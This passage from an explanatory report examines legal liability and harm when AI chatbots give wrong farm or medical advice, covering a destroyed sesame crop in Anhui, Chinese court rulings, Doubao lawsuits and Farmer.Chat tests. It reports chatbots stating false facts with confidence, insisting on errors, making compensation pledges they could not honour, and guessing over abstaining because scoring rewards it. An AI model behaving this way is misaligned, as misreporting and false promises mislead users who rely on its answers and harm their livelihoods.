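# Liability and harm when AI gives wrong advice to people who cannot check it

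## Advice that the recipient cannot check

Advisory AI is any AI system that tells a person what to do or believe about their own situation and leaves the action to them. Examples include a chatbot that names a spray for a maize pest and one that tells a parent whether a feverish child can wait until morning. If the advice is wrong, the person who acts on it bears the loss, at least at first, as a farmer in Anhui, China, did with a sesame crop. Whether anyone else has to pay depends on the country's law, who built the system, who offered it, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer.

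A lawyer who gets a court citation from a chatbot can look up the case in a minute. Many of the people who now ask chatbots what to spray on their crops or what medicine to take have no similar way to check the answer. They include patients who live hours from a clinic and smallholders, who farm a small plot, usually with family labour and little savings to cover a lost crop.

### Four ways to check an answer

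People usually check advice by comparing it with what they already know or with a second source, by trying it on a small scale, or by asking a professional.

The easiest way for people to check advice is to compare it with what they already know, but this can mislead them. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots in each pair reached the same correct diagnosis, but only one recommended the treatment in the clinical guidelines. The other recommended what Indian patients often get, which was antibiotics for the cold, a drug to stop the diarrhoea and an injection for the headache. Most participants preferred the second chatbot, because they were checking its advice against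 expectations formed by years of overprescription. When another 100 people saw the guideline advice with a short note on why it differed from the usual treatment, preferences moved towards it. Both groups were judging screenshots about imaginary patients, so what they would do when ill is less certain.

The obvious place to check advice about a pesticide is the label. *What agro-input dealers know, sell and say to smallholder farmers about pesticides* (Staudacher, Brugger and colleagues, 2021) reports on inspections of 392 shops in Uganda, where a quarter sold repackaged products and about a tenth sold products with no label or marking. Farmers without a label ask other people. *Small-scale Farmer Pesticide Knowledge and Practice and Impacts on the Environment* (2021) reports that 41% of small farmers in Ethiopia relied mostly on retailers for the dose and 30.5% on other farmers. The retailer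 earns money from the sale, and the other farmer may well have got the dose from the same retailer. Patients who ask a drug seller or a relative are in much the same position.

A small trial is probably the farmer's best independent test. Someone who doubts a weedkiller can spray one row and wait a week. But caterpillars keep eating during a trial, a planting date comes only once a season, and spraying one row doesn't show whether there are residues in the grain. Patients can rarely use this method. Colds and most bouts of diarrhoea clear up by themselves, so a useless drug seems to work, which may be part of why the Bangalore participants liked antibiotics. Patients who ask whether to see a doctor can only test the advice by staying at home to see what happens, which means taking the risk they were asking about.

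The remaining option is to ask a professional. For farmers, this usually means the extension service, a public or charitable service that sends trained advisers to farms. *India's AI-Enabled Bharat VISTAAR Platform* (Birthal, Sharma and Singh, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has 1,000 to 10,000 farm households per extension worker, against a recommended 400 to 500. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 1,000 to 5,000 farmers per worker for Kenya. Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome* reports 6,466 farm families per worker in Nigeria in 2025.

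Meera and Sulaiman's *Public Agricultural Extension under Strain and Its Hidden Opportunity Cost* gives a rough ratio of one extension worker to 5,000 farmers in India. It also reports 91,288 filled posts (out of 143,863) and 146.5 million farm holdings, or about 1,600 holdings per filled post. But staff spend much of their time processing subsidies and entering data. Only 3.1% of farm households got technical help from extension staff in the 2018–19 monsoon season, half the share of six years earlier.

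Doctors are scarce in the same places. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) estimates that in 2023 there were 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, 10.5 in India and 36.5 in high-income countries. These are modelled averages with wide uncertainty ranges (6.1 to 18.0 for India), and rural areas almost certainly have fewer doctors per person. Community health workers, local people with short training who give basic care and advice, outnumber doctors in both regions, at 10.1 per 10,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 16.2 in India. Training more people would not close the gap by itself. WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* reports that the African region has 46% of the health workers it needs, yet 943,000 trained health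 workers there had no job in 2024.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Developers then adjust the model to favour answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next word or part of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This basic procedure does not include looking up whether a sentence is true.

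A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each wrong date was as specific as the correct one would have been, so someone who asked only once would have had no sign that the answer was wrong.

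Their explanation compares writing true statements with an easier job, judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a test set, half of it valid statements and half plausible errors picked at random, and use the model as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × share of mistakes when judging.

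The exact version subtracts two corrections, which are small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities fit its training text well. Judging is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The approved dose of one product on one crop in one district seems much more like a birthday than like spelling, so local farm advice is probably among the harder things for a model to get right.

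A model could avoid the bound by answering "I don't know". The usual tests discourage this because most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human graders also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Training on their ratings then strengthens the confident tone.

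Calibration is how closely the confidence expressed in a system's answers matches how often those answers are right. Abstention means not answering a question, and how readily a system should abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Escalation means passing a question or a user from the AI to a qualified human.

Without any of these, the reader has to spot the bad answer unaided. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well 300 lay people do that. They paired patients' questions from a telemedicine site with either doctors' answers or AI answers that four physicians had graded for accuracy. Participants guessed the source correctly about half the time, no better than chance, and felt about as sure when wrong as when right. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'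 answers and said they would be likely to follow them. "Low accuracy" included answers that one physician passed and three marked "maybe", so the answers participants failed to spot were often doubtful rather than plainly false. The model is also old by now. Newer models give fewer bad answers, but the remaining ones are not necessarily easier to spot.

Lay patients have few ways to tell whether well-written advice is medically sound. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots for people with type 2 diabetes, calls this the "fluency illusion". Trust adds to the problem. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer.

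One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up passages in a chosen library and writes its answer from them. In the farm chatbot that Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues describe, software splits manuals, crop tables and video transcripts into chunks and represents each chunk's meaning as a list of numbers. It finds the chunks closest in meaning to the farmer's question, and a language model rewrites them as a plain reply. This helps a great deal if the library holds the answer, but *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not for specialised farm knowledge. Advice on rice pests, for instance, differs between Bihar in India and western Kenya because the pests and the pesticide rules differ. If the search returns a passage for the wrong region, the reply will read as smoothly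 as a correct one.

### The parties, and what a claimant has to prove

The company that built the model probably did not choose that library. A typical service involves a developer, which builds the underlying model, and a deployer, which is the company, charity or ministry that offers the service to users. Often a local partner also brings the service to a village. Digital Green, the charity behind Farmer.Chat, is a deployer; its engineers have adapted a model from OpenAI, a developer, to farm advice. In Kenya the service's users include extension agents employed by the agriculture ministry and "lead farmers" who each support 15 to 30 others, so a farmer who loses a crop may never have used the chatbot.

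In common-law countries such as India, Kenya, Nigeria, England and the United States, the standard claim for harm caused by carelessness is negligence. Suppose a charity's chatbot tells a maize grower to use ten times the right dose of a weedkiller, and the crop dies. The grower has to prove four things.

- **Duty:** the charity owed the grower a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or group. Having invited farmers to ask questions, it would find this hard to deny. The developer of the model, which has never heard of the grower, is further off.
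- **Breach:** the charity did less than a reasonable provider would have done, for example by launching without testing any doses. A wrong answer is not enough.
- **Causation:** the crop would have survived on the right advice. If drought would have killed it anyway, the claim fails.
- **Loss:** the harm is of a kind that the law compensates. Courts accept injury and damaged property more readily than purely financial loss.

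The court may then reduce the award for the claimant's own fault, for example by a third if the grower ignored the correct dose on the label.

Being unable to check the advice helps the grower on that last point, since it is hard to blame someone for not checking when they had no way to. But it makes causation harder to prove, because a grower who had no adviser to consult will often have no agronomist to testify about what killed the maize.

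Product liability makes the maker liable for harm done by a defective product, and in many legal systems the claimant need not prove that anybody was careless. The charity's testing programme might defeat a negligence claim, but it matters much less under product liability. The contentious question is then whether a chatbot's words are a product.

### Compared with what?

Many of these users have no competent adviser to turn to instead of a chatbot, although the comparison so far has assumed one. Staudacher and colleagues also sent local farmers into 94 Ugandan shops in 2019 to buy something for fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates maize. In the study, 97.0% of dealers considered it their job to advise customers, but only 26.6% of these buyers got any advice, and just 53.2% of the products they bought were officially recommended for use.

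Health care is similar. *Two Indias* (Das, Daniels and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of providers in 1,519 Indian villages around 2009. About 68% had no formal medical training, and 8% held the standard medical degree. The degree was a poor guide to medical knowledge, since untrained providers in Tamil Nadu knew more than fully trained doctors in Bihar. *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services* (2026) reports that over 75% of people in rural Bangladesh turn first to an informal provider.

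A chatbot's error rate means little until it is compared with the rate of the same kind of error among the people the user would otherwise have asked. In *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care* (2024), researchers gave simulated patients' complaints to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. It diagnosed 74% of cases correctly, compared with 12% to 52% for primary care providers in earlier studies in countries such as China, India and Kenya. It also suggested unnecessary or even harmful drugs in 85% of trials, compared with 28% to 64% for the providers. The model is long out of date and the comparison runs across separate studies, so the numbers should not carry much weight now. Still, a single score would have hidden that the chatbot was better at naming the illness and worse at leaving out drugs the patient did not need.

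A fault in a popular chatbot can also affect everyone who asks the same question, whereas a dealer's bad habit affects only the customers of one shop. Even a favourable comparison with dealers mostly settles whether the service is worth offering. Courts may consider an activity's usefulness when deciding how much care was reasonable, but a grower who proves negligence recovers damages for the dead maize regardless of how many other farmers the chatbot has helped.

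## A destroyed sesame crop in Anhui and Chinese liability law

On 10 July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu, from Chuzhou in the eastern Chinese province of Anhui, asked an AI app about spraying his sesame. He was growing 150 mu (about 10 hectares), far more land than most Chinese farm families have. The app produced a full plan for killing the weeds and insects by drone. Wu followed it, and the day after he sprayed, his seedlings were dying. He asked Litchi News, a Chinese news outlet, for help, and 新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) carried the outlet's report on 1 August.

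### The wrong weedkiller

The reporter read the chat log, which lists four chemicals. Two are insecticides, 噻虫嗪 (thiamethoxam) and 甲维盐 (emamectin benzoate), which nobody in the report blames for the loss. The other two are weedkillers, 高效氟吡甲禾灵 (haloxyfop-P-methyl) and 氟磺胺草醚 (fomesafen).

Haloxyfop can kill grass weeds in a growing sesame crop without killing the sesame, because it disables an enzyme that grasses need to make fats. Broadleaf plants, including sesame, have a different form of the enzyme and survive. Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds by building up a compound in their leaves that destroys the cells when exposed to sunlight, often within a day or two. Soybean is also a broadleaf plant, but it breaks fomesafen down fast enough to recover. Sesame does not, so fomesafen was likely to kill the crop. Wu told the reporter that the seedlings died along with the weeds, and faster.

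A pesticide dealer near the farm said that fomesafen is for soybean fields and that nobody should spray it on sesame. A farm technician added that growers can use it in some other crops, but only by aiming it at the weeds, because spraying the whole field kills the crop. A drone spraying 10 hectares from the air cannot aim between the plants.

The two weedkillers make a sensible pair on soybeans, since one kills grasses and the other kills broadleaf weeds. The company has not explained the error, but the app may have applied a soybean recipe to sesame. Which chemical suits which crop is the kind of arbitrary fact, like a birthday, that language models often get wrong.

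When Wu challenged the app after the loss, it replied that fomesafen had killed the sesame. This is weak evidence on its own, because a chatbot told about dead sesame will readily supply a cause. The dealer and the technician are better witnesses, but they were speaking about the chemical in general, and the report mentions no laboratory test of the plants.

The accounts differ on which app it was. 新快报 mentions only "AI software". The Guizhou television channel 百姓关注 names Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, in its post *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, nobody has publicly confirmed the product.

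The size of the loss is also uncertain. 探店指南's *安徽滁州67岁大爷听AI洒农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎损失15万，AI该赔吗？* (2026), a self-published post, puts it at about 150,000 yuan, or roughly $22,000. That is a round 1,000 yuan per mu, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a valuation. A court would probably start from the price of the expected harvest, then subtract the costs Wu no longer had to pay and anything he earned from a replacement crop. Two machine-translated headlines in the AI Incident Database also misstate the field's area, giving 150 mu (about 25 acres) as "150 acres" and "hundreds of acres".

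### A year of good answers

Wu had been using the app for more than a year. He told the reporter that he asked it about everything, including when to spray and fertilise, and that its answers had been fairly thorough. He half doubted them at first but gradually came to follow them completely.

A year of good answers is real evidence, but it is weaker than it feels. Suppose every answer has the same chance p of being seriously wrong, independently of the others. The chance of getting n good answers in a row is then

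(1 − p)^n.

With p = 3% and n = 100, this comes to about 5%. A farmer who has had a hundred good answers therefore can't quite rule out that 3 in every 100 are seriously wrong. The calculation also favours the app, because it assumes that Wu would have noticed any earlier mistakes and that the new question was like the old ones. Fertilising a week late may reduce the yield without anybody noticing. Good advice about timing is also weak evidence that the next weedkiller will be the right one.

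The app displayed a warning in small type at the top of the conversation, saying that AI output may contain errors and that users should verify it. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that one sentence of caution in the answer itself would have prevented the loss. He may be right, but he was speaking with hindsight, and experiments on whether warnings change behaviour are better evidence.

Unlike many people who rely on chatbots, Wu had somewhere else to ask. Anhui runs a public farm advice hotline, 12316, and its staff told a local reporter that farmers can call about crop diseases and which pesticide and fertiliser to use. 百姓关注 adds that technicians at township farm stations can visit a field, and that county plant-protection offices examine difficult cases. These are the service's own descriptions, so they don't show how long a farmer waits for an answer in July. The same post advises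 farmers to read the pesticide label and use the product only on the crops listed there. The Litchi News report doesn't cover whether Wu read the label, who sold him the fomesafen or who flew the drone, all of which could matter in court.

A hotline only helps someone who has a reason to call. Ten days after the first report, 深圳新闻网's *农户误信AI建议150亩芝麻全毁* (2026) relayed a warning from the state broadcaster CCTV to verify AI advice repeatedly wherever living things or safety are at stake. The warning is sound but hard to follow for someone who has asked an app about everything for a year. Wu would have needed some sign that this answer, unlike the earlier ones, needed checking by phone.

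The company's customer service staff told the reporter that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the web. They said they would look for the platform and information behind the error and log Wu's loss. The reporter had heard nothing further by publication.

### Why so few farm losses are on record

In August 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Farmers* page listed one incident, Wu's. The database collects published reports, so its count includes only losses that reached the news and then its editors, and is no guide to how many have happened. Losses in local newspapers or complaint files may be missing.

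The number of users suggests that one is far too low. 财通社's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026) cites estimates from the data company QuestMobile that Doubao had 382.3 million monthly users in June 2026, who used it an average of 76.7 times each. That comes to about 29 billion uses in one month. If one use in ten million led to a damaged crop (a made-up rate to show the scale), this app alone would lead to almost 3,000 damaged crops a month.

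Wu's loss was unusually easy to report. The whole field died at once, the chat log contained the instruction, and a nearby dealer could explain what was wrong with it. Most bad farm advice probably does less visible damage. If a dose is too low, some of the caterpillars survive and the farmer loses part of the harvest, which is easy to blame on the weather or a bad batch of pesticide. If the advice comes through a neighbour or an extension agent, the farmer has no chat log. Losing a tenth of a hectare of crops matters to a smallholder but is unlikely to make the news.

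A complaint to the company also doesn't create a public record. Medicines regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients so they can find patterns across cases that prove little individually. Wu's complaint went to a customer service desk. The incident database's entry shows how little an outsider can establish. It lists Wu as both the person harmed and the "deployer" of the AI system, and it identifies the developer only through generic entries for chatbot and language model developers.

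Records of harm to health are also thin. OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, describes a person who used Doubao to identify wild mushrooms, ate a poisonous one despite explicit warnings from the app, and suffered acute kidney failure. The summary is AI-generated and gives few details, but if it is accurate, it is a reason to be careful with Wu's belief that one sentence would have saved his crop.

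### The Hangzhou ruling

The August reports mention Wu's complaint to the company but no lawsuit. If he sued, the closest decision would be a December 2025 judgment by the Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes. It was the first Chinese judgment on an AI provider's liability for a hallucination. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, so what follows relies on summaries, chiefly *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* by Song and Wang (2026), two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons.

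In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college. *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026), an article in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, identifies it as a vocational college in Yunnan. The chatbot gave false information about a campus. When Liang objected, it continued to state that the information was correct, offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it turned out to be wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It acknowledged the error only after he supplied the college's admissions brochure. Liang took the suggestion and sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan.

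Liang's first argument was that the promise bound the company, but the court disagreed. Under Chinese law only people, companies and other organisations can make a binding declaration of intent, and a chatbot is none of these. The court also found that the chatbot was not acting as the company's agent or messenger, and saw no evidence that the company had programmed it to offer compensation. It added that Liang could not reasonably treat the offer as the company's commitment, since chatbot output is known to be uncertain. A Canadian tribunal took a different view of an airline's chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada, although the statement in that case concerned the airline's own fares.

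The court then had to decide whether strict product liability applied or Liang had to prove fault. It held that the chatbot was a service, not a product, because its output has no standard, stable quality that anyone could inspect. The case therefore fell under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which makes people liable when they harm another's rights or interests through their fault. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court reasoned that producing chatbot output is not generally a high-risk activity, that developers have limited control over individual answers, and that strict liability could hold back innovation.

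The first of these reasons is easier to accept for a question about a college than for one about weedkillers. The argument from limited control could also support holding the company liable. A company can't inspect every answer, but unlike a farmer, it can run thousands of test questions and decide which subjects its chatbot should handle cautiously. If the party best able to reduce errors should bear their cost, there is a good case for making the company liable. The court instead examined what the company had done to prevent errors, and it divided that inquiry into three duties.

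- **Illegal content.** A provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits. It has no general duty to check that everything else is accurate. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, which the court read as a duty to make an effort and not as a guarantee of the result.
- **Disclosure.** A provider must tell users that AI wrote the answer and that it may be wrong, and must do so prominently. For professional questions that involve personal or property safety, it must also give conspicuous warnings at an appropriate time and place.
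- **Reliability.** A provider must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry and reach the average level of the market. Services that extend into fields such as health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher requirements.

The company in Hangzhou satisfied all three. It displayed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, had completed the required state security filing, and produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. Liang also struggled to show harm. The false information had not affected any decision he made afterwards, so there was little to compensate. Neither side appealed.

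### How Wu's claim would compare

The ruling would not bind a court in Anhui, since a Chinese trial court's judgment does not bind other courts. But *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决* (黎, 2026) describes the ruling as an important reference for similar cases, and a judge with a new kind of claim would have few other sources to consult.

Wu would begin in a better position than Liang because he suffered property damage, the loss of 10 hectares of sesame. 黎 reports that the court treated Liang's claim as one for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without damage to the claimant's body or property. Such a claim involves no damaged right that could suggest the defendant acted unlawfully, so Liang's case depended on whether the company had broken a duty of care. Under Article 1165, Wu would still need to prove fault and show that it caused the damage.

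The duty about illegal content is unlikely to help Wu. A sentence recommending fomesafen for sesame is inaccurate, and the court expressly declined to make providers check for inaccuracy. Wu could reply that the app recommended something unlawful, because Chinese pesticide regulations forbid users to go beyond the uses on the label. But the duty seems to be aimed at prohibited kinds of content, and a wrong entry in a spraying plan is a poor fit. The argument could also backfire by drawing attention to Wu's own role in spraying the fomesafen.

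Wu's best argument is about warnings. A question about spraying weedkiller over 10 hectares of crops clearly involves the safety of property, and answering it takes professional knowledge. On Song and Wang's account, such a question calls for a conspicuous warning at an appropriate time and place. Wu got a small line at the top of the conversation, presumably the same one that appeared above every other conversation. If that were enough, the separate requirement for safety questions would add nothing to the ordinary notice. The warning would more naturally appear beside the name of the weedkiller, before the farmer buys it, and a useful warning would tell him what to do, such as checking that the label lists sesame.

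The company has several possible defenses. The court found general notices sufficient in Liang's case, and it didn't have to decide how much more a safety question requires, because Liang's question was about a college campus. The passage on safety warnings is therefore guidance that no court has applied to a real loss in the cases reported so far. The company could also say that Wu would have sprayed anyway. He had trusted the app for a year, and it is difficult to prove what he would have done if it had warned him. Finally, the Civil Code allows a court to reduce damages when the injured person was partly at fault, and the hotline and the product label would be the obvious evidence that Wu was.

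It is harder to predict whether the company met its reliability duty. The court set the standard at the average level of the market, so the company may have met it if most general chatbots in July 2026 also drew on open web pages for farm questions, even if they were all taking the same shortcut. The customer service reply that the software has no knowledge base and draws on public web pages still sounds damaging, because a provider that allows its chatbot to write spraying plans could have connected it to the official register of pesticides and the crops they are approved for.

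Wu could find out where the average lies by putting his question to several rival apps. Ideally he would have done it in July, because companies change their models often and an answer from December proves little about what an app would have said in July. If most of the others left fomesafen out, he would have fairly strong evidence that his app fell short. If most of them included it, his claim would be weaker, and more sesame growers in China would be at risk from the same advice.

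He could argue instead that the higher standard applies. But the fields that Song and Wang list all involve life safety or mental health, and a dead crop involves neither. Pesticides can poison people, so a question about how to mix one safely might qualify. Going by the available summaries, a risk to property triggers a duty to warn, and the duty to build a more reliable system begins only when life or mental health is at risk, though the difference between property and life safety is not so clear for a family that lives on one harvest a year.

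Wu's claim looks arguable but far from certain. Song and Wang describe the duty of care towards users who suffer actual harm as an open question, though they mean mental harm and death, especially among minors, the elderly and other vulnerable people. Sixth Tone quotes Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, who thinks courts should consider how much the content could affect users' rights when deciding whether a provider took enough care. That approach would favour Wu, since a provider should take more care with an answer that can kill a season's crop than with one about a college.

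### The refund and burial suits against Doubao

In 2026, two users sued Chuntian Zhiyun, the Beijing company that operates Doubao. They faced some of the same difficulties, but their losses were smaller or more unusual.

财通社 reports that one of them, a man surnamed Li, had to cancel a flight and asked Doubao about the fee. It told him that he could safely cancel and would pay only 5%. He cancelled without checking the airline's website and paid 40%, which he says cost him 600 yuan. When he complained, the chatbot promised to pay him the 600 yuan if it had not recovered the money by 6 May, and generated a written pledge. After that date passed, it told him that as an AI it could not transfer money. Li sued on 12 May. Doubao drafted his complaint and told him that he could win by himself. The conversation became a joke across the Chinese internet, and Sixth Tone describes a wave of parodies.

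The pledge has no legal force under the Hangzhou court's reasoning. Li's other argument, that the wrong fee misled him, is stronger than Liang's because Li acted on the answer and lost money. He still has to show that he would have acted differently had he known the true fee. If his plans had changed and he couldn't fly, he might have had to pay the 40% anyway. His loss would then be whatever he could have saved some other way, perhaps by moving the flight to a later date, and that could be much less than 600 yuan.

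The other claimant, a man surnamed Shi who lives in Jiashan, Zhejiang province, lost his mother on 17 April 2026. A feng shui practitioner had picked 20 April for the burial. Shi thought that an even-numbered day after the death went against local custom, so he asked Doubao, which recommended 19 April as the safest choice. According to 经视直播's *男子让豆包选下葬母亲“吉日”，葬礼后亲戚遇车祸重伤，他把豆包告了* (2026), when he later asked for the best time of day, Doubao gave one but also called 19 April unsuitable, and it did not change its answer when he asked again. By then the family had told everyone the date, so they went ahead. Soon afterwards a relative was badly hurt in a traffic accident, and the family blamed Shi for the date.

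Shi asked the court in Jiashan for an apology and damages. IT之家's *因AI信息前后矛盾影响家庭关系，男子起诉平台要求赔礼道歉* (2026) reports that he did not disclose the amount. Causation is the obvious weakness in his case, because no court is likely to find that a burial date caused a traffic accident. He could more plausibly claim for the family quarrel, which did follow from the contradictory answers. But such distress is hard to value, and the relatives' beliefs played a large part in it.

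The case matters to someone like Wu because of the arguments made at the hearing. Doubao's user agreement describes its output as reference material and not professional advice, recommends consulting a professional on matters with major consequences, and makes users responsible for what they do with an answer. According to 财通社, Shi's side argued that these are standard terms that unfairly add to the user's burden, that a general warning is not enough, and that the company had failed to review its sources. The company denied any fault or infringement. A ruling that a general warning is not enough would strengthen a farmer's case considerably, even if Shi lost. But the court could also dismiss his claim on causation alone, without deciding whether the warnings were adequate.

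The argument about standard terms has some support in the Civil Code, which invalidates standard terms that unreasonably reduce the drafter's liability or increase the other party's. The Code also voids any contract term that excludes liability for personal injury, or for property damage caused deliberately or by gross negligence. Someone poisoned by a mushroom could therefore disregard the exclusion, but would still find it difficult to prove fault. A farmer who lost a crop would have to show either that the term was unreasonable or that the company was grossly negligent, and gross negligence is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

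Neither suit had a reported outcome by 20 September 2026, and no judgment in either has been reported since.

Paying for the service may not strengthen a user's legal claim much. Doubao introduced a paid version in June 2026, costing up to 500 yuan a month. 顾 (2026), in *豆包专业版最高500元包月 对于出现AI幻觉，豆包回复不负责*, quotes the lawyer He Yuan, who thinks that a subscription buys performance, not accuracy, and that payment alone barely changes the provider's duty of care. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reads the Chinese cases differently and expects courts to require more of providers as their control and commercial benefit grow. On her reading, a company that sold a dedicated farming assistant would find it harder to avoid liability than one whose free chatbot answered a farming question.

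Providers do sometimes lose in court. 第一帮帮团's *AI凭空编造获刑信息，平台竟回应AI幻觉难以避免？* (2026) reports on a lawyer who sued the search company Baidu after its AI falsely said they had received a criminal sentence. Baidu replied that hallucinations are hard to avoid, but the court ruled against it. The injury was to the lawyer's reputation among other people who might read the answer, so the lawyer, unlike Wu, did not need to explain why they had believed a chatbot.

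## Farmer.Chat and the testing of farm chatbots

Farmer.Chat, an advice service run by the charity Digital Green, has its own library of material that experts have vetted, unlike Wu's app. The charity has published several tests of how well this works.

By September 2024 the service had about 15,000 users in Kenya, India, Nigeria and Ethiopia, more than half of them in Kenya. Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reports over 1.6 million farmers and 8 million answers as of June 2026, in 16 languages and six countries, now including Brazil and Zimbabwe. That is about five answers per farmer, but use is probably very uneven, since 35% of users asked nearly 80% of the questions in the 2024 data. Kenyan users asked most often about dairy cows and chickens, and the most common topic was pests and diseases, with a peak in the March and April growing season.

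### From a spoken question to an answer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, including Farmer.Chat. All five share a basic design, which the paper illustrates with a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya. The rains are late, so she phones and asks in Swahili when to plant.

1. Speech recognition software turns her question into text, and a translation program turns the text into English.
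2. The system classifies the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and requests the forecast from an outside provider.
3. It finds the planting advice and calendars for beans in Kenya in its library.
4. A language model combines the forecast and the advice into an answer.
5. The translation program turns the answer into Swahili, and speech software reads it to her, 5 to 8 seconds after she asked.

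The 2024 version of Farmer.Chat used OpenAI's GPT-4 to filter and rank passages and the cheaper GPT-3.5 for most other work. Its engineers found that translating into English and back gave better answers than working directly in the farmer's language.

Each step can introduce an error that carries into later steps. If each of five steps were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about one answer in ten would contain a mistake. The farmer hears only the final answer, so she can't tell whether the software misheard the name of her crop.

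### What the 2024 tests measured

Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that the service answered about 75% of questions. Two-thirds of the unanswered questions failed because the library had too little on the subject, and most of the rest had nothing to do with farming. Leaving a question unanswered is better than guessing, which a general chatbot would probably have done where the library fell short.

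The main measure for the answers Farmer.Chat did give was "faithfulness". A language model split each answer into statements and checked whether the retrieved passages supported them. Nearly 80% of answers scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 10% scored below 0.3. One answer that scored 0 was entirely about bacterial blight, when the subject was late blight in coffee.

The faithfulness test measures only whether the model stuck to its sources. An answer that copies a wrong dose exactly from an outdated manual can get a perfect score, so somebody still has to check whether the sources were the right ones.

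The paper's safety tests covered toxic language and gender bias. Gender experts scored the replies to 60 questions and gave 59 points out of 60, deducting one for a weak response about violence against women. Both are reasonable to test for, but a reply that recommended ten times the correct dose would have passed if its language was polite and unbiased.

Many users already relied on the answers. One lead farmer told the researchers that the answers were "100% correct". Another had asked about a cow with lumpy skin disease and was pleased to have saved the vet's fee. Extension agents and lead farmers often tried the advice on their own land before passing it on.

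### Scoring an answer fact by fact

In their March 2026 paper on fine-tuning, Singh and colleagues (a different Singh, also at Digital Green) compare answers with what agricultural experts consider correct. Four experts with 5 to 10 years of experience reviewed a model's answers to real farmers' questions, marked the errors and wrote corrected versions, adding local details such as which pesticides are approved. Two reviewers independently scored a fifth of the answers, and they agreed on more than 90% of doses and application rates. They agreed less often on choices such as organic versus chemical treatment, where practice varies.

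This produced 11,966 corrected answers for farmers in Bihar. Software then used language-model prompts to split them into 110,723 "golden facts", about nine per answer. Each is a single instruction with the details needed to follow it. For example, advice to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare to rice in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, becomes separate facts about the amount, the split and each date. The experts checked the answers but not every fact, though serious conflicts between facts went back to them.

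Digital Green first used the facts for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. The fine-tuned model learns to answer a question with a list of facts. A second model then "stitches" the list into a friendly reply and is instructed to add nothing of its own. In the paper's example of a failure, the reply adds neem oil and natural predators, though neither was on the list.

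The other use was scoring, on 1,197 questions that the models had not seen in training. Software splits a model's answer into claims and matches them against the golden facts by meaning, so "three weeks" matches "21 days". It then calculates

recall = golden facts that appear in the answer ÷ all golden facts for that question

precision = claims that match a golden fact ÷ all claims in the answer

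F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. A separate check tests for contradictions, such as a different dose or "do" in place of "do not".

The paper gives six facts for a farmer who asks what to spray on rice against brown planthopper, an insect that sucks sap from the stems. The table below scores two made-up replies against those facts. The first names no product or dose. The second is precise but recommends 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water instead of 0.5 ml, an error the paper uses as an example of a dangerous contradiction.

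| Golden fact | Vague reply | Precise reply with the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
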